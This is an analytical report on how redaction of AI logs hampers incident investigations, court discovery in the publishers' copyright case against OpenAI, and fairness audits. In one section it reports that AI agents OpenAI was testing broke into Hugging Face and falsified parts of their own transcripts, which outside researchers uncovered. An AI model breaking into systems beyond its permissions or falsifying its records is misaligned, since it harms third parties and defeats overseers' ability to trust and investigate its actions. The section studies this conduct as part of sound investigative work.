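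Suppose that 1 letter in 200 contains a typing error that reverses the order, and that the model always follows the dates as typed in those letters. Suppose it also reverses the order in 1 out of 200 correct letters. Given the log and the wrong answer, the probability that the letter was at fault is

$$\frac{0.005}{0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.005} \approx 0.50$$

So the investigator might as well toss a coin. With the dates left in, a glance at the log would be enough.

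In the third version, the clinic has the complete log and gives Mrs. Tolley's lawyer a blanked copy. The lawyer still has to guess between the same two possibilities, but an expert with permission to see the original doesn't. People who seek logs through the courts can end up in the lawyer's position, as the dispute over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs illustrates. Giving an expert access works only while the original exists, which depends partly on retention law.

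### Finding the other patients

If the fault lay in the redactor or the model, other patients may have received the same bad advice. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping anonymised user and session identifiers with each log entry, which would help investigators find other affected users. But the user here is a member of the clinic's staff. Marian Tolley never used the system, so a session identifier leads to the clinic and not to her. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has separate fields for the number of users and non-users affected, and redaction can make the number of non-users very hard to fill in.

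An investigator might find ten faulty answers that all concern PERSON-2. If the numbering restarts with each request, these could involve ten patients or one patient who appears in ten letters. Placeholders that stay the same across requests would let the investigator count the patients correctly, but the clinic would still need the key table, which links placeholders to names, to warn anyone.

The fault may also be hard to search for. For example, the model might swap the day and month only when a letter puts the day first, as European letters do. If the log blanks every date, investigators can't search for those letters.

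A complaint creates the opposite problem: the investigator has a name and must find the log entry. This is probably common. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If Mrs. Tolley complains and her name isn't in the log, the clinic has to find her entry by the time of the request or the medical details.

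### Replaying the run

To replay an incident faithfully, an investigator needs the exact prompt, the same model version and settings, and any tools in the state they were in at the time. A redacted log no longer contains the exact prompt. If the investigator replays the letter with its dates blanked out, the model may reply that the dates are missing and decline to answer. The investigator could easily conclude that a recent update had fixed the fault, when the model had only received a different prompt.

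Even with the right prompt, one replay proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the fault occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent replays all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, 20 replays have a 36% chance of missing it. It takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

Replay is also the best way to test a suspected cause. *DoVer* (2025), a paper on debugging teams of AI agents, treats any cause inferred from logs as an "untested hypothesis" until someone checks it by running the system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a similar check in its title. An executed counterfactual means changing the suspected cause, rerunning the agent and seeing whether the failure goes away.

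To test whether redaction caused an error, investigators can run the model many times on both the original and the redacted letter. If it gets the order wrong in 2 out of 100 runs with the original and 90 out of 100 with the surrogates, redaction is the main cause. The test only works if someone kept the original, and it sends that original to the model, which the clinic redacted the letter to avoid. A clinic that runs its own model can do this without exposing the letter to an outside provider, but one that uses a commercial cloud model would need permission or a realistic invented letter.

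### Tests of diagnosis from incomplete logs

Controlled tests of investigators working from redacted logs are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from tests that leave out whole parts of a record. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a language model read records of failed runs by teams of AI agents and had to name the agent and the step responsible. With complete records, it named the right agent 62% of the time and the right step 28%. With only the agents' outputs, these figures fell to 51% and 16%.

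The drop makes sense because the inputs help distinguish an agent that reasoned badly from one that received incomplete or altered information. An investigator often has to make the same distinction after redaction.

We can learn less about redacted logs from the size of the drop. Blanking a few names removes much less than deleting every input, so the loss could be smaller. Surrogates could be worse than deletion, because a false date can point to the wrong culprit. A human investigator can also phone Dr. Pryce, which the model in this test couldn't do. Even with complete records, the model failed to find the faulty step nearly three-quarters of the time, so keeping everything doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

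Researchers could easily design a better test by following *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which keeps the run and the correct diagnosis fixed and varies only the evidence that the diagnosing model receives. They could give models and human investigators original, blanked, placeholder and surrogate versions of one log.

### What METR received from OpenAI

An investigation from the summer of 2026 shows how much depends on which records investigators receive. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on site over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed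 account of what the researchers could and couldn't see.

By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction.

The first set of transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, the researchers sampled messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of them already in the first set. This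 time the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a likely agent.

With the fuller set, the researchers discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which supports Pustozerova and colleagues' case for tamper-proof storage. On the same visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

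Names also helped the researchers check for missing data by matching messages to transcripts. If OpenAI had replaced every agent's name with the same label, the researchers would have found it much harder to tell how much was missing. An investigator tracing messages between patients and doctors would have the same need, although patients and doctors, unlike the agents, are people with privacy rights.

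The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test also favoured stretches where such moments were frequent. METR couldn't rule out that these errors caused the apparent order of one set of events. Redacting the dates in a medical log would create the same kind of doubt about the order of events.

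The most serious gap was that outside researchers couldn't use the model that about 95% of the agents involved ran on, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the outside researchers could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun most of them under different conditions.

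OpenAI asked whether the design of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. METR's preliminary answer was that it did, partly because many of the tasks were impossible. That is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but the researchers couldn't run the main model on solvable tasks alone to see whether the behaviour went away. By the standard in *DoVer*, METR's answer therefore remains a hypothesis.

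The terms of the investigation also limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13 and to seven agreed questions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had called for investigations into that shortly beforehand, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Readers of the published report have less evidence than the researchers had, because OpenAI could redact non-public information from it. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They left out one passage because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI also had part of one important agent's name replaced with "[big]". This did little harm, because readers can still tell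 that agent from its predecessor, whose name begins the same way but ends in a number.

METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust this statement, but it comes from people who saw both versions.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the investigation wasn't independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact and could refuse access next time. Another objected to the narrow dates and questions and to the lack of access to the main model. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

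The second objection seems stronger. Most of what OpenAI cut from the public report still exists in the private one, so a regulator or court with the right powers could ask for it. The questions the researchers never got to test are harder to answer, because someone would have to restore the model, rebuild the conditions in which the agents ran, and run them again.

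## The 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs as court evidence

A court can order a company to hand over logs that outside researchers can only ask for. After a federal court in New York issued such an order in a copyright case, OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with so much redacted that the judge called the data unusable.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed, including the Daily News, the Intercept and Ziff Davis. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT passes the articles on to users. ChatGPT may repeat text it memorised in training, which the parties call regurgitation, or look an article up online and base its answer on it, which they call grounding. The logs are the obvious place to check how often either happens.

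### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for the chat logs related to their content. OpenAI said it couldn't readily search the logs because it compresses them for storage, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. According to OpenAI's December brief on the logs (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers eventually agreed. In August 2025 they sent OpenAI a list of the conversations they wanted, and OpenAI began to decompress and de-identify them.

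The size of the sample matters because copying is rare. The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their works. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, and six times as many in a sample of 120 million.

In October the parties disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant part. The publishers say OpenAI had agreed to produce all of it and then backed out. OpenAI says the two sides had not yet discussed the question. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026.

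### OpenAI's privacy objection and the court's answer

OpenAI had a serious case against the order, which covered entire conversations, most of them by people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and no chance to object. OpenAI's de-identification process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. According to two sworn declarations, it is not designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical problems, personal finances or confidential source code.

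Some users might also be identifiable from what remains. OpenAI gave the example of AOL, which released the search queries of 650,000 "anonymized" users in 2006. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Language models that search the web have since made this much easier to do.

OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeals court ruling about wiretaps, which held that a judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations. The court said a protective order, which restricts what recipients may do with evidence, was not enough because they would still hear the irrelevant conversations. And OpenAI pointed out that Judge Wang had let the Times withhold its own chats with OpenAI's models.

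OpenAI proposed a narrower search, in which the parties would look for conversations that contained agreed search terms or shared runs of consecutive words with the publishers' articles. OpenAI would hand over those conversations, and the publishers would get only a label for the type of each remaining one. The publishers estimated that this might have exposed around a thousand conversations instead of 20 million.

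The publishers objected that the method could reveal their lawyers' strategy, and in their November letter to the court (News Plaintiffs, 2025) they called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". I think a better objection is that the publishers would have had to choose the search terms before seeing how ChatGPT uses their work.

Judge Wang found that even conversations with no copied journalism were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. She relied on three privacy safeguards together, which The National Law Review lists as the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order already in force. Judge Stein held that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He considered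 the wiretap ruling a poor comparison because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome option.

Sampling limits the number of people exposed, de-identification makes them harder to recognise, and the protective order limits what the publishers' lawyers and experts can do if they recognise someone anyway. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant to the case. None of these safeguards prevents a lawyer from reading a stranger's account of an illness, so they only partly address OpenAI's objection.

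### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, while its appeal to Judge Stein was pending. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' later brief asking for sanctions, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Dividing by 20 million gives about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang, who used a figure of 15.4 million logs, put the average at over a thousand.

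At a hearing on January 15, 2026, the judge called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly with a lighter touch, as Whitford and Rubenfeld reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026). OpenAI explained that it had "augmented" its redaction tool. According to the transcript the publishers quote, she replied that the added layers had made the data "unusable". She said this from the bench after hearing the lawyers, not on the basis of a test comparing searches of the original and redacted logs.

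OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". The publishers see them as obstruction, but OpenAI may have added the extra layers to remove private details that its process had left in. It had complained to Judge Stein about that problem five days before producing the logs. If so, OpenAI was using redaction to protect privacy, which Judge Wang had partly assigned to the protective order.

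OpenAI was able to deliver a corrected version on January 22, a week after the hearing, because it still had the original text. The publishers say this left only a week to gather evidence, although other dates in their brief suggest about a month. They also say many redactions remain, including those of their names and web domains. The public version of the brief doesn't include the number.

### How masking hides copied journalism

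The simplest way to find copied articles is to search for the publisher's name, its web address or the reporter's byline. If the de-identification software has replaced "The New York Times" with a marker, a search for that name will miss the conversation, even if ChatGPT reproduced an entire article in it.

Removing a newspaper's name is usually an error that lowers a detector's precision, because a newspaper isn't a person. Bylines are a harder case because a reporter is a person, so a detector that removes the name is working as intended, even though the name also appears on a public article.

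The publishers can still compare the wording of their articles with ChatGPT's answers, but redaction weakens this too. Suppose their software looks for runs of ten identical words. A 30-word opening sentence contains 21 such runs. If the redactor removes each word with probability $q$, independently of the others, the expected number that survive is

$$21(1-q)^{10}$$

If one word in ten is removed, about seven runs survive, and the software finds the match. If one in three is removed, the expected number falls below 0.4, so the software usually finds nothing. Real redactions cluster around names and dates, which leaves longer stretches intact than this calculation assumes. A long copied passage also offers many more chances of a match. Heavy redaction should therefore hide short extracts much more effectively than whole articles.

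Evidence of grounding is the most vulnerable to masking. If ChatGPT looks up an article and summarises it in new words, comparing the answer's wording with the article's may not reveal a match. The link or the outlet's name could be the only sign of where the answer came from.

Changed conversation identifiers cause a different problem. *OpenAI faces sanctions fight over ChatGPT logs*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, cites court filings for the claim that OpenAI had hashed the identifiers, or run each one through a formula that turns it into a different string. The public text of the publishers' July brief doesn't contain this claim.

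An identifier could lead back to a user's account, so changing it has a privacy rationale. But the publishers had chosen specific conversations from a list, and they need the identifiers to check which ones arrived and to connect each to information they already have. If OpenAI used a standard hash, the publishers could apply the same hash to their list and match the results, but if it used a secret key, they would need OpenAI's help.

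The check matters because some of the conversations were not the ones the publishers had picked. The publishers say OpenAI replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10% of the sample, though these two figures add up to closer to 9%. They also say the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked something up online.

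### The sanctions motion

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that these date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. They may therefore contain more copying than later conversations. The publishers say OpenAI had already de-identified 78 million of the 88 million by June 2023, which would mean it had a searchable collection all along. But those conversations contain no online lookups, so the 20 million sample is still the main evidence on grounding.

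On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose, while they keep a limited right to use them. They also want it to declare, and tell the jury, that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" grounding and regurgitation, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. Finally, they want their legal and expert costs.

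The redactions are a fairly small part of the motion. Its main allegations are that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its data and kept deleting conversations after an order to preserve them.

| Issue | What the court did | What the publishers allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the whole sample | Ordered it, and affirmed the order | OpenAI broke an agreement | The parties had made no such agreement |
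| Redactions | Judge Wang called the data unusable and ordered a new version | The new version still hides their names and domains | The first redactions were "intentionally robust" |
| Deleted logs | Ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve them; in February 2026 Judge Wang called compliance an "ongoing issue" | OpenAI ignored the order | Keeping chats that users had deleted would invade their privacy |
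| Ability to search | Found that OpenAI's witness was inadequately prepared and that objections frustrated his questioning; ordered a second deposition | OpenAI had already built search tools and used them | The publishers are trying to "rewrite history" |

Outsiders can't properly judge the allegation about searching. It rests on an OpenAI employee's second deposition, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most of that testimony is redacted in the public court documents. Several sentences in the brief introduce an admission by the witness, but the admission itself is redacted.

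OpenAI opposed the motion in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. OpenAI also argued that the publishers were complaining about routine practices in heavily contested lawsuits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

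In July, Judge Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for their replies, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The site's coverage of Judge Stein's orders through late November 2026 lists no ruling on the sanctions motion. Judge Stein gave the publishers until November 25 to seek judgment without a trial on their grounding and output claims, with the last brief due on December 18.

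The deletions seem to be stronger grounds for sanctions than the redactions, if the publishers can prove them. OpenAI replaced the over-redacted logs within a week of the hearing, but the publishers say it told them it can't recover the deleted ones.

### What safety investigators can learn from the case

The case shows that a company can technically comply with an order to produce logs and still make them very hard to use. That could happen in a safety investigation too, because the company under investigation would often be the one running the redactor. The publishers could tell that something was wrong because they knew which names should appear in the logs, and they had a judge who could order a new version. An investigator might lack these advantages. Even with them, the publishers got the corrected version 38 days after the first.

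Redacting less also posed relatively little privacy risk here, because unmasking "The New York Times" reveals little about the user who mentioned it. The investigator in Marian Tolley's case needs the dates of her treatment and perhaps her job, which are much more revealing. Judge Wang's order therefore doesn't show that a court would, or should, require a hospital to restore such details.

The sample would be of little use for investigating a single incident. Twenty million conversations are enough to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles, even if it does so only once in 100,000 conversations. But if OpenAI held 20 billion logs, a random sample of 20 million would have a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. Someone investigating harm to one patient needs that patient's log and whatever the model read from tools. This case was about consumer chats, not agents.

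The case also doesn't measure how much de-identification damages evidence in general. The tool had unusual extra layers, the parties were opponents with a lot of money at stake, and neither the judge's remarks nor the publishers' brief gives the tool's recall or precision.

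## Checking for bias when names and demographic details are removed

Organisations sometimes remove names, race or sex to prevent bias as well as to protect privacy. A model can't directly use information it isn't given. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, cite two 2024 studies in which language models preferred job candidates whose profiles suggested they were white to those whose profiles suggested they were Black. If the signal is a name, replacing every name with a placeholder blocks it, and nobody has to retrain the model or work out where the bias came from.

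However, models can often infer the hidden trait from other details, and auditors need the trait to check whether the model treats groups differently.

### Race in notes that never mention it

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and white patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The best model scored an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random white patient, so random guessing would score 0.5.

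Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others may reflect differences in care. For example, "bruising" and "reddened" predicted that a patient was white, possibly because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten of the notes. The team chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and the researchers conclude that human supervisors couldn't tell if a model was relying on race. But the model would also have scored about 50% on these notes, so the test doesn't show that models can identify race better than doctors can.

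A simulation shows that patients' race can affect a model's treatment recommendations even after race is removed from their notes. The researchers invented a treatment that eligible white patients received more often than eligible Black patients, then trained a model on these decisions and the redacted notes. When the gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was 3 points, and when the training gap was 30 points, the model's was nearly 10. A model given each patient's race would presumably have reproduced more of the gap, so removing race probably reduced the bias without eliminating it.

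### Language models and anonymised résumés

Tan and colleagues tested 18 language models on 4,100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnic groups and of men or women. The models identified ethnicity and gender accurately, with F1 scores above 0.9. They seemed to rely on the listed languages to identify ethnicity, because F1 fell from about 0.97 to 0.13 when the researchers removed them. But the researchers removed languages last, after the other clues, so they never tested whether those clues were enough on their own.

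In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) used 620 Australian résumés that listed English as the only language. Nine smaller models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were right every time when the clues were explicit and 9% to 69% of the time when the clues were subtle, so the 76% average depends on how many explicit clues the researchers included. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that in German résumés written by language models, gender was easy to recover even after gender-neutral rewording, but ethnicity was not.

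A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged six to seven points, with Chinese and white men generally near the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Chen and Xiao, by contrast, found that any consistent difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

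Candidates' languages may explain part of the disagreement. When Tan and colleagues varied only the languages on their résumés, each of the four models they tested chose the Chinese-associated version most often. Chen and Xiao kept languages the same. An employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the job advertisement doesn't ask for it, so some of the gap may not be ethnic bias. The two teams also used different models and measured outcomes differently. In one test, Tan and colleagues selected only the top scorers, which can turn a tiny difference in scores into a lost place on a shortlist.

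An audit can also make models look biased. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, the models mostly picked whichever came first. In one comparison, they seemed to choose minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the 0.8 that US regulators commonly treat as a warning sign. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models called it a tie at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. This flaw doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' results, because they allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders.

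### What an auditor loses

Suppose Dr. Nasser's clinic uses a model to decide which referrals are urgent, and doctors later check 1,000 of its decisions.

| | Patients | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Group B | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The model is 94% accurate overall, which might well satisfy the clinic. But its error rate for group B is three times that for group A, and a log without group labels shows only the bottom row. That row would be the same if 54 of the errors had involved group A and six had involved group B, which would give both groups an error rate of 6%. Even an auditor who knows that group B has 100 patients can conclude only that its error rate is between 0% and 60%.

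An auditor may also need more than one demographic label per person. Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that a model can look acceptable when the auditor compares races and sexes separately but still do badly for a narrower group, such as women of one race.

Auditors can test for bias without real patients' demographic labels by swapping names. They send the model two copies of a letter that differ only in the patient's name, such as "Marian Tolley" and "Amina Yusuf", and compare the answers. If a redactor replaces both names with PERSON-2, the model receives the same prompt twice, so the test can't detect any bias the model has about names. The test can still detect a faulty redactor, since a difference between the answers may mean that one name got through. This check is useful because some name detectors miss more names from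 some backgrounds than from others.

To test the model itself, the auditor has to either bypass the redactor or swap the clues that redaction leaves in, as Tan and colleagues did with hobbies and languages.

Surrogate names cause a different problem. If the software replaces Amina Yusuf's name with Joyce Amery, any bias about names depends on the false name. An auditor who uses the names in the log to guess patients' backgrounds will put her in the wrong group.

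### Race-blind charging in California

California uses redaction to hide race from prosecutors while keeping it available for later checks. Since January 2025, state law has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a redacted police report. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that a second review then uses the full file, and that the office must document any difference between the two decisions and make the data available for research. Offices may exclude crimes such as homicides and hate crimes from the blind review, but *Justice without Sight?*, a law review article, notes that they must publish their exclusions and the reasons for them.

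Half of the state's 58 counties reported using bc2, a free tool, according to its developers' paper, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026). Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The tool extracts the text of a police report, then uses GPT-4.1 to find the narrative and replace identifying details with placeholders such as "[Victim 3]". If the model has changed too much of the other text, the software rejects the result and tries again. The law requires removing names, explicit mentions of race, and descriptions of skin colour. The tool also removes precise locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour.

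In 3.3% of 1,067 police reports used as a test, bc2 left in at least one detail that the law requires offices to remove. It missed a name in 2.1%, compared with 66.6% for OpenAI's Privacy Filter and 71.3% for Presidio. The developers had improved their prompts using errors in these same reports, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new ones.

Walia and colleagues also estimated how well a reader could tell white from non-white arrestees within a county:

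| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the removals the law requires | 0.702 |
| After bc2's removals | 0.627 |
| Only basics, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

By this measure, bc2's extra redactions remove 43% of the racial information that the law leaves in beyond the basics. The figures assume that the redactor misses nothing. They also come from statistical models that use clues scored by a language model. Experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at guessing race.

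It isn't yet clear whether blind charging makes charging fairer. Poggio reports that a study in Yolo County, which adopted it in 2021, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. But there may have been no difference before blind charging either. A randomised trial should give a better answer. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a plan to send half of incoming cases through blind review and half through the usual process, then compare the outcomes. Walia and colleagues say the trial has finished but give no results.

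Even a perfect redactor would have limited effect, because prosecutors see the full file before making the final decision. Software also can't easily remove race from photos and videos. Prosecutors using the tool told its developers that blind review adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case. Public defenders object that bias in policing affects who gets arrested. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors in some counties might assume every unnamed suspect belongs to a disadvantaged group and treat everyone more harshly.

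The design's most useful feature for auditors is that it keeps the original file, which lets them compare blind and final decisions by race. They could not do this if offices kept only the redacted reports.

### Three ways to get group labels

One remedy is for a trusted party to hold the demographic labels separately. The clinic gives each patient a random code and sends the trusted party a list matching codes to groups. An auditor later sends the trusted party the codes of the patients for whom the model was wrong, and receives only the error rate for each group. The labels never reach the model or the clinic's ordinary logs. But somebody still has to collect the labels, and if a group is very small, its error rate can reveal what happened to an individual.

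Patients can also volunteer their race or ethnicity. This is usually the most accurate source, but some will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. Suppose half of group B answers, and those 50 patients account for only four of the group's 15 errors. The measured error rate would be 8% instead of 15%. This could easily happen if patients who decline because they distrust the clinic also have less complete records, which lead the model to make more mistakes.

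Tomar simulated missing labels in tasks based on US census data. The audit's recommended method for reducing bias changed less often when some labels were hidden than when the whole audit was rerun with a different random seed. This offers limited reassurance about real audits, because Tomar hid the labels only from the bias-reduction methods and used all of them to measure the results, which an auditor with missing labels can't do.

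The last remedy is to infer the labels. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and the area where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to group $k$:

$$\text{probability of group } k = \frac{u_k v_k}{\sum_j u_j v_j}$$

Here $u_k$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $v_k$ is the share of the group that lives in the area. The sum covers every group, so the probabilities add up to 1. US rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race for credit other than mortgages, so regulators relied on inferred race in a 2013 case against Ally Bank and in several later ones.

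Inferred labels can be mostly right and still hide much of a disparity. In the clinic example, suppose the method correctly labels 80% of group B but also puts 5% of group A in group B. It is right for 93.5% of patients. The inferred group B now contains 80 real members and 45 people from group A, and its expected error rate is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.15 + 45 \times 0.05}{125} = 11.4\%$$

The rate for the inferred group A is 5.2%, so a threefold difference looks like a twofold one.

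This calculation assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption can fail. They matched North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance prices by postal code. Labelling mistakes varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and were correlated with prices even after statistical controls. An audit could therefore overstate a disparity as well as understate it.

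The method also needs surnames and addresses, so the organisation has to infer the labels before redacting the text. A language model could guess groups from the redacted text instead, but it would label people by how closely they fit a stereotype. It would probably misclassify a Malay applicant who doesn't mention the Malay language or a mosque.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, use these data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Its reasoning is that users can also cause bias, and that lower-risk tools, such as some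 that assess permit applications, can still exclude people from public services.

The current rule is Article 4a of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Six conditions apply:

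- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
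- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The same conditions apply to the newly included organisations, which may look only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

Under the first condition, an organisation should try name-swap tests on invented letters before using real patients' ethnicity labels. But those tests can't measure the error rates for real patients, so the clinic would have a good argument for using the labels. The ban on access by other parties seems hard to reconcile with giving the labels to a trusted third party, unless that party has its own legal basis for holding them. Once the organisation deletes the labels, a later auditor can't recheck its figures.

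In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of data be strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to The National Law Review. The final text includes the necessity test, but the digital rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards. The permission covers many more organisations than before, although each must meet the old conditions. Article 4a doesn't require the newly included organisations to check for bias.

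## Legal duties to remove data and to keep records

Privacy rules push organisations to strip details from prompts and delete old ones, while newer AI laws require some organisations to keep logs. These duties conflict less than they seem to. Investigators face a bigger problem because most logging duties don't specify whether a log must include the prompt, an agent's tool calls or changes to its memory.

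### Rules that push organisations to remove data

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. Its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle specifies how many days data may be kept or which details must be removed.

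Both principles depend on the purpose, so they don't always favour redaction. If Dr. Nasser's clinic asks a model whether lisinopril raised Marian Tolley's creatinine, the model needs the dates but not her name, so minimisation doesn't require the clinic to remove the dates. Investigating mistakes is also a legitimate purpose, so the clinic can keep a log for it, but must be able to justify what the log contains and how long it is kept.

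In the United States, HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only as much health information as the task needs, unless the information has been de-identified. The rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so Dr. Pryce can send Dr. Nasser the whole letter. A hospital can't safely assume that this exemption covers what it sends to a cloud company's model, because the company doesn't treat patients.

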